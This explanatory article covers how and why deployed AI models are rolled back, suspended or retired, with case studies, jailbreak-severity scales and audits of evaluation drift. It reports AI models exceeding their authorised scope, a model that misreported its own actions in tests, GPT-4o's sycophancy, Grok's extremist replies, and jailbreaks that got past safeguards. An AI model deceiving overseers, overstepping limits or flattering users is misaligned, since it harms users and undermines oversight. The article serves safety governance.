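# Withdrawing deployed AI models: grounds, procedures and records

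## What withdrawing an AI model means and who can do it

Withdrawing an AI model means taking a model that people already use, or one version of it, out of use. A developer may do this because the model's output harms people, because the tests that justified its release no longer apply to it, or because the documents published with it are false. Withdrawal is only partly like a product recall. Who can withdraw a model, and how completely, depends on how it reached its users. Many models are services that people use over a network, and their operator can stop them for everyone at once. Others are files on many people's computers, beyond the control of any one company.

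### From developer to user

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer computes by training on data. A host supplies the software and computers needed to run the model and answers requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A deployer builds the model into a product or process, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool for sorting insurance claims. The end user works with that product, often without knowing which model it contains.

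One company can fill several of these roles, and one model can have several hosts. Anthropic trains the Claude models and serves them through its own API, while Amazon also serves them on Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *模型弃用*, the Chinese edition of its page on model retirements, partner-run platforms set their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one host and still available on another. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, retires them region by region. A deployer who learns that a model has been retired therefore still has to check which hosts and regions are affected.

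Each party can withdraw only what it controls. A developer can stop offering the model through its own API, a host can remove the model from its platform, and a deployer can switch its product to another model without waiting for either. An end user can do little except stop using the product. A developer's decision to withdraw a model can also affect models built from it. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it follows the same schedule for versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own data.

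All of this assumes a hosted model, whose weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners run. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and host the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, but only those whose access the developer controls. It considers the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for this difference in a passage on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. It says that providers must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and that how they released it, for instance as open source, affects what is reasonable.

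### Snapshots and aliases

The name of a model can cover several versions. A snapshot is one fixed version, and an alias is a name that the host can point at different snapshots over time. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, and each undated name from that generation on, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is a snapshot.

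OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias that OpenAI often points to a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A deployer's test results from 23 November applied to a superseded version by 25 November.

Who notices a withdrawal depends on whether products call the model by an alias or by a snapshot's full name. A host can point an alias back at an earlier snapshot, and every product that uses the alias switches without a code change. A product that calls the faulty snapshot by its full name keeps using it until the host turns that snapshot off, and then the product's requests fail.

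A model's behaviour can change even when its snapshot is fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model name but may change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen for harmful material, and the sampling logic that picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. These changes occasionally cause small differences in what users see.

### Terms for taking a model out of use

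Companies use different names for the stages of a model's life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "retired" for a model that no longer answers requests, and OpenAI uses "shutdown". Both companies use "deprecated" for a model that still works but whose end they have announced. The terms below describe actions rather than stages.

- A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one that the developer still trusts. In April 2025 OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and put an earlier version back.
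- A restriction keeps the model in use while limiting who may use it, how much, or for what. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI decided to give only a handful of partners its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- A suspension takes the model out of use for a time, with return possible once certain conditions hold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went out of service for 18 days in 2026.
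- A retirement is the planned, permanent end of a model's service. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 3 on 30 June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026.
- Withdrawal is the general term for taking a deployed model, or one version of it, out of use. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o in April 2025, although GPT-4o itself remained available.

The main practical difference between a retirement and a withdrawal for cause is how much notice deployers get. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for a publicly released one. OpenAI makes an exception where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", so deployers cannot count on six months in those cases.

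A developer can take a model out of service without deleting its weights. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines it as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amended *Article 3* leaves both definitions unchanged.

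When a company switches off a model that banks and hospitals already use, most people would call that a withdrawal, but under the Act it is closer to a recall. With a hosted model, withdrawal and recall will often coincide, since one action cuts off both existing and new customers. Below, "withdrawal" has its everyday meaning except in discussions of EU law.

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning the working products, but not separately for the models inside them. Yet under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Anyone using that power has to apply the definitions for systems to models.

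The Act also divides the parties differently. A "provider" is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose a software firm builds a triage assistant on Claude and a hospital uses it. Under the Act, the firm is a "downstream provider" and the hospital is the deployer, though developers use "deployer" more loosely to cover the firm as well.

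### The case for keeping a model in use

A model stays in service because someone has judged it safe and useful enough. That judgement needs evidence, most of which comes from the model card, the evaluations and the incident record.

A model card is the published document that states what a model is, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. Long versions are often called system cards, and developers also publish shorter documents of this kind. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly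 strengthened its protections in response.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation (a test of what a model does under set conditions) to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. These results are good evidence about those two models on that kind of task, but a later Astra would need a new test.

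An incident record is a dated account of a failure, its effects and what people did about it. Developers and deployers keep their own, and some public bodies collect reports from the news. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), for example, contains an AI-generated summary, an explanation of why the launch was classed as an incident or hazard, and a notice that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views. An entry like this can alert a deployer to a problem, but deciding whether to withdraw a model also requires knowing which snapshot failed, when, on what request and with what result.

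These documents are most useful together. A deployer learns from the card which version the developer tested and for what uses, checks the card's claims against the evaluations, and uses the incident record to see whether the model behaves in deployment as it did in testing. Even sound test results are of little help if they come from a different snapshot, and if nobody was monitoring the model, an empty incident record is only weak reassurance.

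### A cancelled release is a different matter

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own.

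OpenAI did not withdraw the model in the sense defined above, because the model had never been released to the public, though several reports described it as scrapped or cancelled. No outside product depended on it, and OpenAI had no customers to move to another model and no earlier version to restore. GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. The decision did not cover the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September. OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later ones, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In a separate event in September, OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got answers from an outside chatbot through a flaw in network settings. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* noted that this involved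 a different model.

The faults could have justified a withdrawal if they had been discovered after launch. Misreporting is a particular problem for anyone who keeps an incident record, because deployers often rely on an automated agent's own summary to learn what it did. If the summary is unreliable, they need logs that the model does not write.

### Three kinds of ground

Harmful output is the most obvious reason to withdraw a model. The harm may be an injury, a security breach or material that nobody should have been able to obtain. EU law reserves the term "serious incident" for a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

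The evidence that supported a model's release can also become invalid, either because the test was found to be faulty or because the model or its surroundings have changed since. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was an improvement, and OpenAI's notice mentioned no harm, but image test results from those three days no longer reflected the service's performance.

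Evidence about a model's safety can become outdated even if its weights don't change. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. Programs that run the model as an autonomous agent used to hit the limit and stop several minutes into each hour. With the higher limit they become practical, and some people use them for political destabilisation and theft of trade secrets. The company had tested the model, but under conditions that no longer held.

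The remaining ground is false documentation. A model card may describe a safeguard that is missing, or report a test on a different version. People can disagree about whether a document is false. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its published commitments, and it did not depend on the model having harmed anyone.

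Acting on the second or third ground may be reasonable even while a model appears to be working well, because a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose a deployer logs 10,000 independent uses and finds no failure. The true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of 10,000 clean uses is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. At a million uses a day, the same rate would produce about 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure, which is optimistic for harms that take months to appear or that users have no reason to report.

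Evaluations are largely meant to cover that gap by testing for rare or severe failures before they affect anyone. Once an evaluation no longer applies, the risk may be as low as before, but nobody has good grounds for saying so. False documentation spreads the problem to other organisations. A deployer using a hosted model cannot inspect the weights and has to rely heavily on what the developer publishes, so an error in the model card can lead a hospital or bank to deploy a model it would have rejected had the card been accurate.

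Many outdated tests and mistaken model cards will not warrant withdrawing a model. The developer can often correct the model card or repeat the test within days, and restrict the riskiest uses in the meantime. An abrupt shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. The case for withdrawal is stronger when the missing evidence concerned a severe risk and the developer cannot replace it quickly.

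## Which harmful outputs should lead to withdrawal

Any chatbot with millions of users will sometimes give a harmful reply, so a developer that withdrew a model after every such reply could not keep one in service. But waiting for proof of widespread injury would usually mean acting too late. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges someone to review, restrict or withdraw a model. With triggers in place, developers and deployers don't have to decide during an incident which harmful outputs should lead to withdrawal.

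### What a trigger contains

"We will act if the model behaves dangerously" is too vague to work as a trigger, because two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether to act. A workable trigger for harmful output specifies:

- **Measure:** the kind of reply that counts, described closely enough that two reviewers would usually agree, and who or what does the counting.
- **Traffic:** the snapshot, products and languages it covers, and whether reviewers look at all requests, a random sample or only the conversations that users report. One bad reply per 1,000 reported conversations is far less alarming than one per 1,000 of all conversations.
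- **Threshold:** the number or rate that obliges someone to act, and the period over which they count.
- **Alert:** the role that receives it, the deadline for a decision, and who covers nights and weekends.
- **Default:** what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

Suppose a company runs a health assistant. Two nurses read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day from the live snapshot. If they confirm that one reply recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, the safety lead on call gets an alert within 15 minutes and has two hours to decide whether to turn off answers about doses. If the lead has not decided by then, the engineer on duty turns them off. The engineer needs the authority to do this without asking anyone else. Otherwise, the answers will stay on when no senior staff can be reached.

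### Choosing the threshold

The threshold depends first on severity. For the worst outputs, such as a sexualised image of a child or working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, one confirmed case should be enough to stop the feature that produced it. For milder faults, such as rudeness or flattery, a better threshold is a rise over the previous version's rate, since no version will be free of them.

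The number of people a fault affects depends on how often it occurs and how many people see it each time. A reply that a chatbot posts publicly may have thousands of readers, while a private one usually has one. The same bad reply is also more dangerous from an agent that can open customer records than from a chatbot that can only display text. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft's position is that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique that caused it.

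Some harms are much harder to reverse than others. A company can correct a wrong invoice, but nobody can reliably recall an intimate image once people have copied it. Where the harm is permanent, withdrawal should require less evidence, and the operator should pause the feature before investigating. A mistaken pause has drawbacks, but the operator can usually end it within hours.

Another question in misuse cases is whether weaker tools already give the same help. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do that too.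 On this evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 would have denied attackers very little help with the reported vulnerabilities.

This argument applies to knowledge and skills that an attacker could get elsewhere. It is much weaker when the output itself does the harm. If an image tool sexualises someone's photograph, that person is harmed just as much even if other tools could have done the same.

### Rare failures and large numbers

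After 15 days the two nurses will have read 3,000 conversations. If they have found no dangerous doses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. As in the earlier example of 10,000 clean uses, this bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of n clean conversations in a row, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. For a small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three.

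The same arithmetic applies to pre-release tests. If a model gives no harmful reply in 3,000 tests and then serves 10 million requests a day, the result is compatible with up to 10,000 harmful replies daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

A release rule of "no failures in 3,000 tests" is therefore weaker than it sounds. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass it about 74% of the time and then, at 10 million requests a day, produce about 1,000 harmful replies daily. To be 95% confident of fewer than ten a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

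Developers can tighten this bound by testing the kinds of requests where they expect failures. Suppose only one request in 1,000, or 10,000 a day, is of a kind that could produce the harmful reply. If 3,000 tests used only requests of that kind and none produced the reply, the bound would be about ten harmful replies a day instead of 10,000. This holds only if the developer has identified the risky requests correctly and the test prompts resemble what users type. It doesn't hold against attackers, who search for prompts that work and reuse them.

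Live monitoring provides far more data, but only after people have been exposed. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers read 3,000 random replies a day, they have about a 26% chance of finding a harmful one on any given day. Their chance of having found at least one reaches 95% after ten days, and by then the model has given about 10,000 harmful replies.

An automated classifier can screen every reply, but most of its flags may be wrong, so the threshold for withdrawal should use the number of harmful replies that people confirm. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. On a day with 10 million replies, 1,000 of them harmful, it would flag 900 harmful replies and about 10,000 harmless ones. The false flags alone would set off a trigger of 5,000 flags every day. Flags are still useful for choosing which replies people check,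 because a random 300 of them would include about 25 harmful replies, whereas 3,000 replies drawn at random from all traffic would usually include none.

Chance also matters when some failures are tolerable. Suppose a developer accepts a mild fault in one reply in 10,000, and reviewers read 10,000 replies a day. They would find at least one fault on 63% of ordinary days, so a threshold of one would be useless. A threshold of four would cause a false alarm on about 2% of ordinary days, or roughly once every seven weeks. If the fault rate rose fivefold, reviewers would find four or more on about 73% of days, so the developer would probably know within a day or two. A threshold of one suits only faults the developer does not accept, however rare.

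All these calculations assume that somebody has decided what to look for. In the best-known rollback of a chatbot update, nobody had.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for mental health.

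OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes intended to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the shift, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

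The results before release were mostly good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, especially those for behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the release process.

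The warning came from the expert testers who try each new model by hand. Some were concerned about the update's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable, so the rollback ended around Tuesday 29 April, five days after the rollout began. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT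 each week at the time.

A trigger based on user ratings would not have caught the problem, because the ratings had helped to cause it. The earliest effective trigger would have been a comparison before release. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred prompts in which a user describes a reckless plan or a false belief, and held the release if the new version endorsed the plan or belief clearly more often. A fault this common can be detected without a very large sample. If the old version did so for 5% of prompts and the new one for 10%, testing each on 500 prompts would give a difference about three times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. This trigger would probably have stopped the update before 24 April.

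A rule about testers' doubts could also have worked before release. If two testers independently reported that something felt wrong, the release would wait until someone had written a specific test for it. Such a rule would hold up some good updates, so the delay should be short.

During the rollout, reviewers could have compared a few hundred random conversations from each version. If their checklist had included sycophancy, they could have reported the problem on Friday 25 April, about two days before OpenAI changed the system prompt. Otherwise, they might have judged the new version warm and supportive and approved it.

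OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B test results look good. These commitments cover releases and do not set a level of sycophancy at which OpenAI must roll back a model already in use.

### Grok's public replies and image editing

Ten weeks later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to shut off a feature of its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly when users of the social network X address it in a post. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds into the bot restored outdated instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The instructions included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", matching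 the tone of the post, and keeping replies engaging. Grok began echoing extremist posts, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. It disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 PM. If "morning" meant Pacific time, Grok stayed online for at least three hours after xAI had seen the problem. The company then removed the instructions, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

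Public praise for Hitler is severe, easy to recognise and quick to spread, so a threshold of one confirmed reply would have been reasonable. If the person on duty had been required to pause public replies within 30 minutes, the episode would have ended that morning, or possibly sooner with overnight monitoring. xAI could have investigated the cause afterwards, because pausing replies was the right response whether Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Musk said on 9 July, or xAI's own instructions were to blame, as the company later said.

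X acted more slowly over Grok's image tools in January 2026, after reports that people were using them to sexualise photographs of women and children. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X limited some image functions to paying subscribers, which the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "monetising abuse", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns about sexualised images*. On 14 January X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Musk appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" and said he knew of no naked images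 of minors that Grok had made.

Nine days passed between Ofcom's first contact and the general block, which was reportedly easy to get around (TechSpot, 2026). Limiting the tool to subscribers may have reduced the number of abusive images, but it did not help the people in the remaining images. Because the harm was so severe and hard to undo, X should have turned off the editing of real people's photographs for everyone after the first confirmed image. A trigger should also require the operator to check that the block works before closing the incident.

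### Grading jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Failure rates in ordinary traffic are a poor measure of a jailbreak's danger, because an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that uses four criteria to judge how serious a jailbreak is when it gives access to cyberattack capabilities.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
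|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models give the same help | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
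| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

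Capability gain depends on which tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale helps in deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but none of its levels requires withdrawing a model. When Anthropic outlined the scheme in June, it promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. A mitigation could be an improved filter with the model still running, and the promise sets no time limit for confirming the severity. The scale also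 covers only cyberattacks that depend on a jailbreak, so it could not have graded the GPT-4o update, which flattered users who had not tried to get past its safeguards.

Comparing a model with existing tools is also difficult when those tools include other companies' poorly protected models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, reports that the estimated cost of breaking four models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. An attack that cost $58 to develop drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. If attackers can get some kind of help cheaply from Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that gets only the same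 help from Fable 5 should score low on capability gain. That is reasonable for one decision, because withdrawing Fable 5 would not stop the attacker. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to keep its own model in service. Developers would also need to regrade old jailbreaks whenever a rival fixed or withdrew the less protected model.

It also matters who assigns the severity score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has experience of reporting such findings, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set the timetable for fixes alone and do not guarantee that they will act. Governments can dispute a developer's assessment too, as the US government did before the export order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

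Industry is moving towards a shared scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of a framework with four very similar criteria, each scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the score for capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. A jailbreak that gets a zero may still be harmful, but should be handled under ordinary platform policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then.

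*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closer to connecting severity with action. It assesses severity by how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain the technique. It then lists responses of increasing strength: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It recommends stronger and faster responses to higher risks, but does not specify which risks call for which response.

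A developer could fill that gap by adding deadlines and default actions to Anthropic's levels. For example, if a second team reproduces a jailbreak rated CJS-3 and engineers have no tested fix within 24 hours, the developer would limit cybersecurity work to verified users. For a reproduced CJS-4 jailbreak, it would suspend the model if there were no tested fix within four hours. The right deadlines depend on how quickly attackers could use the technique, which the ease-of-weaponisation and discoverability scores help to estimate. The developer should publish the deadlines before an incident so that outsiders can check whether it met them.

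## When the safety evaluations are out of date

The safety tests that support a model's release cover one version of the model under one set of conditions. If either changes later, the results may no longer justify keeping the model in use, even if it has never given a harmful reply. (Results that were wrong from the start are a separate problem.) Developers and deployers therefore need to decide in advance how long a result remains valid and what happens to the model when that result expires.

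### How a sound result stops applying

In the simplest case, the host replaces the model snapshot behind a name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Tests of the older model therefore no longer described the model served under its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

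A new system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule can also change the system around a model while its weights stay the same. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026, it kept the weights and added a new safety filter. The system can differ between hosts too. Azure filters content by default, unlike OpenAI's own API, so an evaluation result from one may not hold on the other.

A safety evaluation can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. A test of dangerous abilities measures what people could get the model to do with the prompts and software available at the time, and users may later find better methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. This kind of change is easy to miss because the changelog shows no update.

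Test questions can leak into training data. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites research that puts the useful life of a fixed test set at 6 to 12 months, after which this overlap makes scores meaningless. A leak cannot affect a snapshot whose training has already ended, but if the developer repeats the test on a newer version, that version may have learned the answers. A refusal test would then make it look safer than it is, and a test of dangerous knowledge might make it look more capable than it is.

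Finally, people may start using the model for something its evaluations didn't cover, even though the results still hold for the original use. A shopping assistant tested on questions about deliveries will get questions about drug interactions once a pharmacy adopts it.

### How four models changed in a year

Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, measured how well an audit's results still apply after a year. In the test, a model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether an imaginary investment fund should invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's university and name, using the name to signal gender and origin. One run presented 216 founder profiles to a model 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six models on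 six pitches in October 2026. Over 13 months, the study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

The main measure was how much more money went to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities. Facchini expressed this "elite premium" as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A d of 0.2 is conventionally small. Facchini examines only how long the measurement stays true, and does not argue that the premium is unfair, since a degree might be useful information for an investor.

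| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | OpenAI still served it under the same name | 0.47 | 0.37 (successor gpt-5.6-sol: 0.34) |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 (successor gemini-3.7-flash) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, removed it from the access path used in the study on 14 May 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 (successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
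| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 (successor mistral-large-2512) |

Three of the four models were no longer available to re-test. The fourth, tested under the same name with identical prompts, had a premium about four fifths as large as before. In 2025, a fund that rejected any model with a premium above 0.40 would have rejected gpt-4.1 and accepted DeepSeek's model. A year later, the same rule would have led it to accept gpt-4.1 and reject the successor to DeepSeek's model.

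The form of the bias changed too. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement. At Mistral, the gap narrowed slightly in euros, but the effect size d more than doubled because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

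The direction of the bias was far more stable. The premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in October it passed a strict statistical test in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but that the audit result applies only to one model on one date, and recommends auditing successive models together. A deployer could then expect the bias in the next model, but would still have to measure that model to check it against a limit such as 0.40.

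The evidence that gpt-4.1 itself changed is weaker than the evidence that the other three disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The fall in the elite premium was significant across individual calls, but not when the analysis accounted for there being only 36 founder names. The 2025 responses also did not record which model had answered. Some models' results changed considerably within five weeks: Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 and gpt-5.6-sol from 0.34 to 0.17. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not say how much of this was ordinary variation. For gpt-4.1, the five-week repeat gave 0.38, almost the same as in September, which makes a real change over the year more plausible.

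New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and each audit is valid for up to a year. The rule did not cover Facchini's models, which chose investments. If it had, an audit from 14 September 2025 would have been valid until September 2026, although three of the four models were no longer in use by 1 June.

Providers' notice periods do not cover a year either. Mistral and OpenAI promise six months for generally available models, Together AI gives two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider gave less than it had promised. Mistral gave three months for mistral-large-2411. OpenAI gave the same for gpt-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI did not say whether it was using its exception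 for safety or compliance.

### Why outsiders cannot see the expiry

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit obsolete. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for example by altering the infrastructure, filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The new filter on Fable 5 was version drift, and the redirect from gemini-3.7-flash was product drift.

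Version drift may leave no record, unlike product drift, which often leaves a dated entry on a changelog or retirement page. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Facchini could not establish which kind of drift, if either, explained the results for gpt-4.1.

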